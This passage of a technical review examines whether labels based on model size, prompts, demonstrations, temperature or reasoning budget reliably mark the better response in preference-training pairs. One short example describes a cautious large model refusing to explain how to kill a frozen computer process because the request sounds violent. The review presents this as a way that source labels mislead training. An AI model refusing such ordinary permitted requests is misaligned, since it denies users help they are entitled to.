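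McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) then ran a public contest to find more cases, described in *Inverse Scaling*. They received 99 entries and awarded prizes to 11 tasks. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, and larger models more often corrected the mistake. In another, the model has to end a famous quotation in a new way. The researchers suspected that larger models rely more on memorised text and less on the prompt. They attributed other failures to imitation of faulty reasoning in the training data, to an easier task within the real one, and to demonstrations that were correct but misleading.

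Many of these trends did not hold when *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model family with up to 540 billion parameters. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single demonstration to the prompt removed the steady decline on the first four. But on several tasks the largest model had only recovered to about the level of the smallest, so ranking answers by model size would still have been useless there.

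The evidence on more recent models is indirect, but it mostly favours larger models. Curci and colleagues measured 43.5% on TruthfulQA for Qwen1.5-7B and 31.0% for Qwen1.5-4B. They used a multiple-choice version with six demonstrations, so this does not repeat the original experiment. Gema and colleagues gave the contest tasks to current reasoning models and found little decline as reasoning grew longer, but they did not vary model size. Larger Qwen3 models do better on *Inverse IFEval*, whose instructions resemble the contest tasks in which training habits override the prompt.

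Saxena and colleagues found 13 types of question on which smaller models clearly beat larger ones in at least three of the four model families they tested. Many of these involve comparing several images. On BLINK's jigsaw questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat the 32-billion-parameter model by 22 points. On BLINK as a whole, the smaller of two Molmo 2 models scored 63.5% and the larger scored 59.3%. Three of the researchers checked 127 of the questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly. They attributed about 84% to real errors by the larger model and the rest to ambiguous questions or bad answer keys.

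Which model does better also depends on the prompt. When Saxena and colleagues asked both models to reason step by step, only 96 of the 375 reversals remained at the original threshold, and in 101 the larger model was now clearly better. This was partly because the smaller models got worse.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a similar dependence among text-only problems. Across 31 models and 1,485 problems, models with at least 70 billion parameters did better than those with 10 billion or fewer on 48.1% of problems and worse on 7.7%. Hakim attributed the reversals to overlong answers. On those problems, limiting answer length raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and cut the small models' lead from 44 points to 15. The limit put the large models ahead on the mathematics and science problems but did not narrow the gap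 on reading comprehension. The effect is probably smaller than it looks, because Hakim selected problems that the large models tended to fail, where almost any change of prompt would be more likely to help them than hurt them.

### Is the better answerer the better teacher?

Even when the larger model writes better answers, a student model trained on them may not learn more. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then used SFT to train five small students on each set of answers. They scored the students on two tests in which a GPT model compares answers.

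Within a family, the larger model was not reliably the better teacher. Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B did better than Llama-3.1-405B. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, as one of the two best teachers overall. GPT-4 did worse than the open models in a direct comparison. The researchers suspected that its answers scored lower because they were shorter and the GPT evaluators tended to score longer answers higher, so the result may reflect the evaluation method as much as GPT-4's quality as a teacher.

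Xu and colleagues explain the pattern by compatibility: a small student may struggle to learn from answers that are unlike anything it would write. They combine quality and compatibility in one score,

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

where $r$ is the average reward-model score of a teacher's answers, $L$ is the student's average loss on them before training (higher when the answers are less likely under the student), and $\beta$ sets the weight of compatibility. With their setting of $\beta=3$, a teacher with a reward of 12 and a loss of 1.0 gets 3.0. A teacher with a lower reward of 10 and a loss of 0.7 gets about 3.2 and ranks higher.

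However, compatibility added little to the prediction. The rank correlation between the compatibility-adjusted score and the students' results averaged 0.89, while the best of three reward models reached 0.87 on quality alone. The weakest reached only 0.57, so the choice of quality measure mattered far more than the adjustment for compatibility. Better answers generally taught better, but the relationship was too weak to rank the top models within a family correctly.

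In the experiment, reward scores rose with model size in every family except Phi-3, which supports using size to decide which of two answers is better. The results are therefore less of a problem for source labels than the paper's title suggests. They do cast doubt on using the largest available model to write answers for imitation.

Xu and colleagues left preference training to future work, but experiments by Curci and colleagues provide some evidence on it. With OLMo2-1B as the rejected model, replacing a 7-billion-parameter chosen model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the average result for all five students by 0.3 to 0.7 points. With Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected model, going from a 4-billion to a 32-billion-parameter chosen model helped three students slightly, left one almost unchanged, and cut the gain for Gemma2-2B from 1.6 points to 0.3. The researchers did not search the same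 learning rates in every run, so differences this small may not come from the chosen model. Still, making the chosen model much larger clearly did not improve results to a similar degree.

### When size can stand in for quality

Parameter count is a reasonable label when both models are dense, come from the same family and generation, and answer with the same prompt and reasoning setting. The label is more reliable when the gap in size is wide. A twofold gap can be enough, as it was for Geng and colleagues, but the comparisons by Saxena and colleagues suggest that it does little to prevent the smaller model from giving better answers on particular subjects.

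In any other case, the developer should measure which models give better answers on a sample of the target prompts. These cases include models from different families, MoE models paired with dense ones, models with different reasoning settings, and subjects where smaller models are known to give better answers, such as puzzles that span several images. If the prompts cover several subjects, each subject needs its own sample.

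The measurement is cheap because the developer ranks two configurations once instead of labeling every pair. Suppose a judge compares the two models' answers to 200 prompts. At Lambert's estimate of less than one cent per model comparison, this costs under $2. If the judge prefers the larger model's answer in 120 cases, the win rate is 60%, nearly three standard errors above an even split. A result of 104 to 96 would be well within chance, and the developer would have no good reason to label either model's answers as better.

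## Prompts, demonstrations and sampling settings as a ranking

A developer with only one model can still infer labels by changing its setup. The model might answer with a careful prompt and then a careless one, with five demonstrations and then one, or at a low temperature and then a high one. The first premise depends on whether the supposedly better setup gives better answers on average.

### RLCD: asking for a good answer and a bad one

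In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, 2023), Yang, Klein and colleagues widened the contrast by explicitly asking for a bad answer. The method starts with a model trained only to continue text and a conversation that ends where the assistant should reply. A script makes two versions of the conversation, adding "(harmless response)" just before the reply in one and "(harmful response)" in the other. The model continues both, and the script labels the reply to the harmless version as chosen. The researchers train a reward model on these pairs, then use PPO to train the original model to score higher on it.

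They changed only a few words between the two prompts, so that the prompts would differ as much as possible in the quality they ask for and as little as possible in everything else. To widen the gap in that quality, they tagged the assistant's earlier turns with the opposite description. The positive prompt therefore shows an assistant that has been harmful so far and is about to give a harmless reply.

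Yang and colleagues tried the method on harmlessness (16 pairs of descriptions), helpfulness (one pair) and story outlines (three pairs), with about 40,000 prompts for each task. LLaMA models with 7 billion or 30 billion parameters generated the responses, and the student model always had 7 billion parameters.

They compared RLCD with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the same LLaMA model writes two responses to one ordinary prompt and then judges which is better. They also had that judge relabel RLCD's pairs, so only the labels differed. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the student trained with RLCD's source labels.

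| Alternative to RLCD | Writer and judge | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 7B | 84.8% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| RLAIF | 30B | 60.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| RLCD pairs, relabelled by the judge | 7B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| RLCD pairs, relabelled by the judge | 30B | 54.6% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, source labels won easily. With the larger model, they led slightly on harmlessness, roughly tied on helpfulness and lost on outlines. At the larger size, human raters were more favorable to RLCD, rating it level on helpfulness and slightly ahead on the other two tasks.

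The small judge was very poor, which explains much of the gap. A separate reward model, trained on human comparisons, agreed with the judge's labels on only 44% of the harmlessness pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Giving the larger judge some worked examples let RLAIF beat RLCD on harmlessness by 57.9% to 42.1%, although the resulting student answered most prompts with the same empty apology. Developers in 2026 have far better judges, so these results are weak evidence that prompt labels would beat judged labels today.

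They are better evidence about the first premise. The same separate reward model agreed with the prompt labels on 54% of harmlessness pairs and 68% of helpfulness pairs from the small model, and on 60% and 74% from the large one. The labels were right more often than not, but even in the best case about a quarter were wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this as an objection to RLCD, since a model may misunderstand the instruction or sample a bad answer to the good prompt. Its remedy is to have the model score both responses as well, which is less simple than labelling by source alone.

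### What leaks from the prompt into the text

A prompt rarely changes only the quality the developer intends. In early trials, some of RLCD's positive descriptions mentioned politeness, and the student quickly learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many of those mentions. When they used descriptions that dealt only with harm, the student often gave harmless replies that had nothing to do with the conversation.

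Training on the small model's pairs also changed the length and variety of the student's replies. After helpfulness training, they averaged 118 tokens, against 79 for the untrained model and 35 for the one trained with RLAIF. After harmlessness training, only 66% of their three-word sequences were distinct, against 97% with RLAIF, because the student kept refusing in similar words. Some of this may suit the task, since a helpful answer often needs more detail and many of the prompts deserved a refusal, but the labels don't distinguish useful changes from side effects.

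Developers sometimes want a prompt's effects to carry over to the student model. In *Open Character Training* (2025), GLM 4.5 Air writes the chosen responses under a system prompt that describes a personality, and the training data leave that prompt out so that the student learns the personality from the text alone. A developer who does this should expect the student to pick up the prompt's other effects too.

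### A better-sounding prompt can be worse

RLCD's negative prompt asks for a bad answer, so it is fairly safe to assume that the resulting answer will be worse. That kind of assumption is riskier when both prompts ask for a good answer and the developer only expects one of them to work better. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a case where the expected order was reversed. The researchers had two Cantonese models answer 60,850 prompts, twice with a plain system prompt and twice with an added instruction to be extremely detailed and comprehensive. They labelled the detailed versions positive in advance, then had Gemini 3.5 Flash score all the answers.

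The plain prompt scored higher with both models, by 3.78 to 3.53 out of 5 with the larger and 3.25 to 2.79 with the smaller. When the smaller model's responses were compared directly, the plain version won on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed one on 19.9%, with the rest tied. This is probably partly because the smaller model was already skipping its reasoning in most responses, and the extra instruction seems to have made this worse. Its score for complete reasoning was 1.7 with the detailed prompt and 3.0 with the plain one. The researchers dropped the prompt labels and chose their pairs by score.

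### Demonstrations help models that need them

A model trained only to continue text might follow a bare question with an answer, a list of similar questions or a forum argument, because the question could appear in many kinds of document. Each demonstration narrows the possibilities by showing that an answer comes next, how long it should be and what tone to use. This is why ALMoST could treat extra demonstrations as a sign of quality, though the measured gain was small.

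Instruction-tuned models already answer questions without being shown how. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked solutions still help them with school and competition mathematics. After the researchers corrected an error in the scoring script, models such as Qwen2.5 did as well or better without examples. Eight examples had first seemed to beat none because the script took the last number in each response, while the prompt told the models to put their answer in a box. The examples had led the models to finish in a way the script could read.

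Cheng and colleagues then varied the number, relevance and quality of the examples:

- **Number.** Using no examples was best in most settings. The occasional gains from adding some were around 0.2 percentage points.
- **Relevance.** Picking examples by similarity, diversity or complexity gave results comparable to or worse than using none.
- **Quality.** Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max were generally better examples than the traditional ones, but only occasionally beat having no examples.

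Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually did little damage, which suggests that the models mostly didn't use them. Examples did clearly help older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B. Earlier research also reported that the order of examples had an effect, but Cheng and colleagues note that most of that research used weaker models. A label based on the number of examples doesn't account for their order, relevance or quality.

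Demonstrations can substantially reduce the accuracy of reasoning models. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models DeepSeek-R1's solutions to closely related problems. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%. Accuracy fell further with each added example in all five models.

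The researchers found that models often copied steps from a similar-looking problem or took the wrong lesson from it. In one case, the example ruled out choosing two neighbouring seats, while the actual problem ruled out only three in a row, but the model still applied the two-seat rule. Removing the example before the model wrote its final answer recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

Other results show that whether adding examples helps depends on the model and on the numbers of examples compared. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) found that too many relevant examples made some models worse at classifying software requirements. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B got sharply worse with a few examples and partly recovered with more. For that model, the rule "more examples are better" would be wrong between none and a few but right between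 a few and many. *Absurd World* (2026) reports that examples consistently lowered accuracy on puzzles with altered rules, though its researchers could not establish why.

On some tasks, examples still give current models information they lack. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that examples helped two Gemini 2.0 models with unfamiliar algebra. The gains levelled off at around ten examples, and in most cases accuracy fell after 50.

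Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with one right answer. In open-ended conversation, examples can still change a response's tone and layout, which may help it win comparisons without making it more accurate. But for current models, the number of examples in the prompt is a safe label only if the developer has tested it on the task.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Labelling a low-temperature response above a high-temperature one seems natural, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested the effect of temperature on 13 models, using 50 questions from each of two benchmarks. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and the other seven lost at most 10.

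In the six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of completed but wrong answers did not rise. Temperature labels on these models would be mostly right, but many pairs would contrast a readable answer with gibberish, and a student that already writes readable text would learn little from those pairs. In the other models, the difference between temperatures may be too small to label. Common filters that drop the least likely tokens also shrink the gap, and the best of them brought the fragile models back to within six points of their accuracy at temperature 0.7.

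Hard, exact tasks are more sensitive. *Control the Temperature* (2025) defines the sampling risk of a partly written response $x$ as

$$\text{s-risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[R([x,v])\big]$$

where $R(x)$ is the accuracy the model gets by always taking the top token from there on (greedy decoding), and the second term is its accuracy if it samples one token $v$ first and then continues greedily. The risk is concentrated at certain positions. One unlucky digit can ruin a calculation, while a different adjective in a letter usually does no harm.

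*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests Phi-4 on converting and recovering nested expressions. Its accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1. On expressions only two levels deep, accuracy stayed between 53% and 63% throughout. A label that ranks greedy decoding above temperature 1 would make sense for the deep expressions but much less for the shallow ones. Greedy decoding can supply only one response in a pair, because two greedy responses from the same configuration would be identical.

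### More reasoning and more samples

A larger reasoning budget helps mainly when the problem is hard and the model uses the budget. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B answered 160 questions at low and high effort. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the questions that people found hardest. It gave no advantage on the easiest third, so preference labels based on effort would have been close to arbitrary for those questions.

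A higher limit may also change nothing. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), which tests searching through text, a model usually spent 600 to 850 tokens on reasoning whether its limit was 1,000 or 20,000, so responses produced under those two limits differ only in their labels. A tight limit can even be worse than no reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that skipping the reasoning stage gave better results than cutting it off at a fixed budget.

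Developers who build preference pairs from reasoning traces often use correctness to choose the preferred response. In *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026), the model writes database queries 16 times with reasoning and 16 times without. If all 16 attempts without reasoning are correct, the response without reasoning is preferred. *DAST* (2025) ranks the shorter response higher when both are right and the longer one higher when both are wrong. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) cuts both traces to the same length and ranks them by the result, so length can't explain the preference. All three methods require checking the answers, so none of them labels preferences by source alone.

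The number of samples is a more promising setting. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* that self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and keeps the most common answer, used computation more effectively than a bigger reasoning budget. A developer could decide in advance to label the majority answer above a single sample. That would be a source label, but it works only where answers are short enough for matching ones to be counted, and the two responses will often agree.

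### West-of-N is a judged label

Sampling many responses and pairing the best with the worst looks similar, but it needs a judge. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) first trains a preference model on existing comparisons. It then samples 64 responses to each new prompt from the student and runs a tournament to find the best and worst according to that model. All 64 come from the same configuration, so their quality can't be ranked by how they were produced. A different preference model could pick a different pair or reverse the order.

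A large $N$ lets the judge avoid close calls. Suppose its estimate of the probability that one response beats another is never off by more than $\epsilon$. Pace and colleagues prove that, as $N$ grows, the label on the selected pair is correct with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$, which is 80% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The proof assumes that some pair of possible responses has a certain winner. In their experiments, training on pairs from $N=2$ made the reward model worse, because the judge had to label every pair, including the close ones. With larger $N$, the new reward model soon outperformed the original.

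Pace and colleagues also argue that labels based on prompts or model size have a built-in weakness, because the responses may not resemble what the student writes. Their pairs improved reward models more than RLCD's did. The comparison is a little unfair to RLCD, though, because its responses came from LLaMA or PaLM 2, while the student was a T5 model. If the student had written both responses under contrasting prompts, they would have been closer to its normal output.

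### Which response to reject

A low-scoring sample can be more useful to reject than the worst one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares pairs taken from different points in a prompt's distribution of reward scores, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. DPO worked best with a chosen response at the maximum or near $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected one near $\mu-2\sigma$. If the scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, this means rejecting a response that scores about 2, even if another scores 0.5. Pairs with very small reward gaps gave poor results, but no choice of pair left the student worse than before training.

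The overall quality of the two responses matters too. *AIR* (2025) reports that pairing a response scored 9 with one scored 7 works better for training than pairing a 3 with a 1. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results that averaged 9.35 points higher across the benchmarks than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), lowering the sampling temperature made the two responses more alike and improved training, until they became too similar to tell apart.

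All these experiments used judges to score the responses, but they still suggest how to design a source label. The rejected configuration should give competent answers that are noticeably worse than those of the preferred one. Very high temperatures and absurd instructions make the ranking more reliable, but they produce rejected responses that a good student would never write.

### What fixing the model gains and loses

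Using one model removes differences in authorship. With one model $\pi$ and two setups $s_+$ and $s_-$, the ideal reward for source labels becomes

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,s_+)}{\pi(y\mid x,s_-)} + c(x)$$

When one model writes both responses, a habit that is equally common under both setups, such as opening half its replies with a compliment, cancels out, though it might not if two different models write them. Habits that the setup changes still show up as differences between chosen and rejected responses, as RLCD's "Thank you" did. Mixing models can also cause problems that are hard to diagnose. *More is Less* (2025) reports that students trained on safety data from several models tended to learn shortcuts for telling chosen from rejected responses. The researchers suspected that some responses were less relevant, but after they filtered for relevance, attacks on the student succeeded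 about as often as before.

The drawback is usually a smaller gap in quality between the two responses in each pair, which makes training less efficient. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality trained a model about as well as the full set of 16,500.

A developer can widen the gap in quality between the two answers with stronger prompts, but the pairs then become too easy. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which quality varies around an average set by the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1. A judge whose errors have the same standard deviation gets 75% of ordinary pairs right but only 52.8% of pairs whose quality differs by 0.2 or less. If the two prompts' averages are 3 apart, labeling by prompt is right on 57.4% of such close pairs, but few pairs are that close. The researchers suggest milder contrasts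 for larger models, whose answers probably vary less.

### When the rules conflict

Two configurations are easy to rank when one has the better prompt and any other differences also favour it. When one has the better prompt but the other has more reasoning, the rules conflict, and counting how many favour each side won't help because the effects differ so much in size. In ALMoST, for example, a good prompt outweighed a fourfold difference in model size.

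The effect of reasoning can also depend on the prompt layout. In *TimeStampEval*, the best layout reached about 90% accuracy without reasoning and the worst about 38%. Reasoning added up to 36 points to the worst layout, which still left it well behind. The best layout could gain only about 10 points, so the benefit of reasoning measured on one layout may not carry over to another.

As with models of different sizes, it is therefore better to compare the complete configurations on a sample of the target prompts and drop any pair too close to rank reliably. A sample of 200 prompts would easily have revealed the reversed prompt label in *CantoneseLLM v2*. At the rates its researchers measured, the plain prompt would have won about 108 comparisons and the detailed one about 40.

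## How often the weaker source wins a single pair

A test on a few hundred prompts can establish which of two configurations is better on average, but the second premise also requires the better one to win enough of the individual pairs.

The distinction between the generator-level delta and the sample-level delta comes from Lee, Zhou and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Delta*. If $q(x,y)$ is the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the sample-level delta is

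$$d = q(x,y_w) - q(x,y_l)$$

A pair is reversed when $d$ is negative. When a developer measures both deltas on the same prompts and scale, the generator-level delta is the average of $d$ over all pairs.

That average doesn't show how much the deltas vary from pair to pair. Suppose the chosen model's answers score one point higher on average and the sample-level deltas follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is one point, the rejected answer scores higher in 16% of pairs. If the standard deviation is three points, this happens in 37% of pairs, even though the generator-level delta is the same.

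### The arithmetic of right and wrong answers

If a strong model answers 70% of prompts correctly, a weak one answers 40%, and their successes are independent, then only the strong model is right on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of prompts, and only the weak one on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. Both are right on 28% and both wrong on 18%, so 46% of the pairs are ties. A source label therefore gets 42% of the pairs right and 12% wrong, and its choice in the remaining 46% is arbitrary with respect to correctness.

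Independence is unrealistic, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The strong model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, and the weak model gets 70% and 10%. Their averages are still 70% and 40%, but only 4.5% of the pairs are reversed. The table compares this case with the two extremes that the same averages allow.

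| How the models' successes overlap | Correct order | Reversed | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 42% | 12% | 28% | 18% |
| Half the prompts easy, half hard | 34.5% | 4.5% | 35.5% | 25.5% |
| Weak model right only where the strong one is | 30% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| As little overlap as possible | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

In every row, the correctly ordered share exceeds the reversed share by 30 points, which is the difference in accuracy. If the models' accuracies are $a$ and $b$, and both are right on a share $ab + c$ of the prompts, then

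$$\text{correct order} = a(1-b) - c, \qquad \text{reversed} = b(1-a) - c$$

The number $c$ is zero when the models are independent and positive when they tend to answer the same prompts correctly. Shared difficulty reduces both shares by the same amount, and those pairs become ties. The reversed share is smaller, so it falls by a larger proportion. Among pairs where only one response is correct, the source label is right 78% of the time with independent models and 88% in the example with easy and hard prompts.

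The errors of real models overlap a great deal. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures this with 15 small models on Fermi estimation, the rough guessing of unknown quantities. Across questions, the correlation between the errors of two single answers was 0.59 when they came from different models and 0.91 when they came from the same model. After the researchers subtracted each question's average error, two answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated, which fits the idea that each prompt has its own difficulty and the rest is luck. The overlap was not noticeably greater between models from the same family than between other models.

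Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on the HELM benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A preference pair made of two matching wrong answers may contain almost nothing to learn from.

A large average gain can also come with many ties. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) compares large and small models from the same families in four languages. The large model was more accurate on every dataset, by 26 to 33 points on the reading test Belebele. But it got most of the questions wrong on the harder MMLU-ProX-Lite, so if source labels always preferred its answers on that test, most of the chosen answers would be wrong.

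### What a gap in Elo ratings implies

Conversation has no answer key, so developers often compare chat models by Elo rating. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give the formula for the expected result of model A against model B:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating is 100 points higher, $E_A$ is 0.64, so the weaker model wins about 36% of comparisons. A gap of 200 points reduces that to 24%, and a gap of 400 to 9%. In the early Anthropic experiment, the largest model beat the smallest 84% of the time, equivalent to a gap of about 290 points, and beat the second largest 55% of the time, equivalent to a gap of 35.

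The 36% includes half of the draws, because Elo counts a draw as half a win. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets that Tang and colleagues studied from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models. If 35% of comparisons end in a draw, a model rated 100 points lower wins 18.5% outright and loses 46.5%.

Draws were about as common when the two ratings were far apart as when they were close, becoming slightly less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps. The prompt was a better predictor, with draws 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated as highly objective. A developer who uses a much weaker model for the rejected responses should therefore expect fewer reversed pairs but nearly as many draws.

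### Giving the weaker model four attempts

All of this assumes one response from each model. If the weak model answers four times, with a 40% chance of success each time, the probability that at least one answer is right is $1 - 0.6^4$, or 87%, which is higher than the strong model's 70% on one attempt. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) similarly reports that, with the same amount of compute, many samples from a small model could solve more problems than a few from a larger one.

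Unequal difficulty reduces the advantage here as well. When problem $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the average chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

In the example with easy and hard prompts, the weak model succeeds within four attempts 99% of the time on the easy half and 34% on the hard half. The average is 67%, not 87%, so four attempts by the weak model do slightly worse than one by the strong model. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves more generally that the gain from extra attempts depends on how many problems the model almost never solves.

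Someone must also find the right answer among the four, because one picked at random is still correct only 40% of the time. With a reliable checker, four attempts from the weak model could be a better source than one from the strong model, but the labels would then depend partly on the checker.

### How the weaker model comes out ahead

The weaker model wins some pairs by luck. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. If the strong model gets 90% of such questions right, a weaker model that only guesses will be right where the strong model is wrong in 2.5% of pairs.

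Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between larger and smaller models. They used BERT models, which classify text instead of writing it. On one dataset, BERT-Large was wrong and the smaller BERT-Base right on 4.5% of the examples. But two copies of BERT-Base fine-tuned with different random seeds disagreed on 8%, so most of those reversals could be noise. The researchers then trained 50 models of each size. Across three datasets, BERT-Large was 2 to 10 points more accurate overall than the much smaller BERT-Mini, but less reliable on at least 1% to 4% of examples. Some of those examples had wrong or disputable reference answers, but others did not. Drawing a new sample would not fix preference pairs where the larger model is less reliable on the prompt.

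A strong model can also lose by writing too much. Hakim found that on the problems where small models did better, the large ones wrote 202 tokens on average and the small ones 127. These problems made up 11.3% of a reading-comprehension test but only 3.9% of a science and mathematics test. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which an 8-billion-parameter model worked out how three plant genes interact, then repeated the same hesitation 59 times until it ran out of tokens. It never gave an answer, so a weaker model that guessed the right letter would have beaten it.

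Refusals have a similar effect. A cautious large model might decline to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the request sounds violent, while a smaller one gives the command. Training on the source label would then teach the student to refuse.

On an easy prompt, the two answers can be equally good. If a user asks for the capital of Norway, both models will probably write "Oslo", and the label records only which model wrote which answer. Harder prompts can also produce near-ties. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, collected answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to 29 tasks, choosing pairs of similar quality. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When two judge models compared the same answers 50 times, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and on one question 56% did. Labels from judges are therefore also unreliable for such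 pairs, and an apparent win for the weaker model may only reflect inconsistent judging.

The last case is a right answer with bad reasoning. A weak model could simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and get 1/4, which happens to be correct. Suppose the strong model correctly divides both numbers by 16 but miscopies the result as 1/5. The weak model's response is better if we judge by final answer, so the source label is wrong, but a teacher who wanted to reward the method would call the label correct.

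A false positive is a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats it as a widespread problem in small and large open models. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), a manual check found flawed reasoning in about 8% of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers, and in 30% at the hardest level. The rate was also about 30% for problems that the model solved only once in 256 attempts, so answers that are right by luck often have flawed reasoning.

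Stronger models also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) selected 32 questions for which a baseline model's correct answers had all relied on invalid reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was invalid in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), larger models found the right final answer more often, but the share of solutions that were right at every step levelled off. Model size may therefore be a better guide to which response has the right answer than to which is better reasoned.

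### Reversed and tied pairs in real datasets

Intel's Orca preference dataset has 12,859 pairs, and the chosen answer always comes from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The data-labelling company Argilla suspected that the chosen answer was not always better. Its *Clean an existing preference dataset* describes how the company shuffled the two answers in each pair and had a version of GPT-4 Turbo score both. The judge scored the rejected answer higher in about 2,000 pairs (16%) and scored the two equally in about 4,000 (31%). Among pairs with a clear winner, it disagreed with the original label a little under a quarter of the time. GPT-4o disagreed with the size labels of Geng and colleagues at a similar rate, about a fifth of the time.

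These counts are approximate. Argilla's script also records a tie when the judge fails to return a score, so some ties are missing data. The judge may also have favoured answers from its own model family, in which case the true number of reversals would be higher.

Argilla then dropped ties, pairs whose winner scored below 8, and questions that matched a mathematics training set. A model trained on the remaining 5,922 pairs did better than one trained on the full dataset. This result doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the reversed labels, because Argilla tested the corrections and the filtering together.

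Sun and colleagues checked size labels against known answers instead of a judge's opinion. They paired larger and smaller models of the same family on school mathematics problems and on questions that require several Wikipedia searches. A pair counts as ordered if exactly one of its two final answers matches the known answer. The shares below follow from the rates they report.

| Larger and smaller model | Task | Correct order | Reversed | Not ordered |
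|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B and 3B | Search | 18.8% | 2.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 4B and 1.7B | Search | 17.1% | 2.1% | 80.8% |
| AceSearcher 7B and 3B | Search | 17.6% | 3.2% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Search | 15.7% | 1.9% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B and 1.5B | Mathematics | 15.6% | 8.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 4B and 1.7B | Mathematics | 13.6% | 6.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 1B | Mathematics | 12.5% | 6.3% | 81.2% |

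The weaker source rarely wins a pair outright, but pairs in which the label is demonstrably right are also rare. When the answer key could rank one response above the other, the label favoring the larger model was right 85% to 89% of the time on search but only about two thirds of the time on mathematics.

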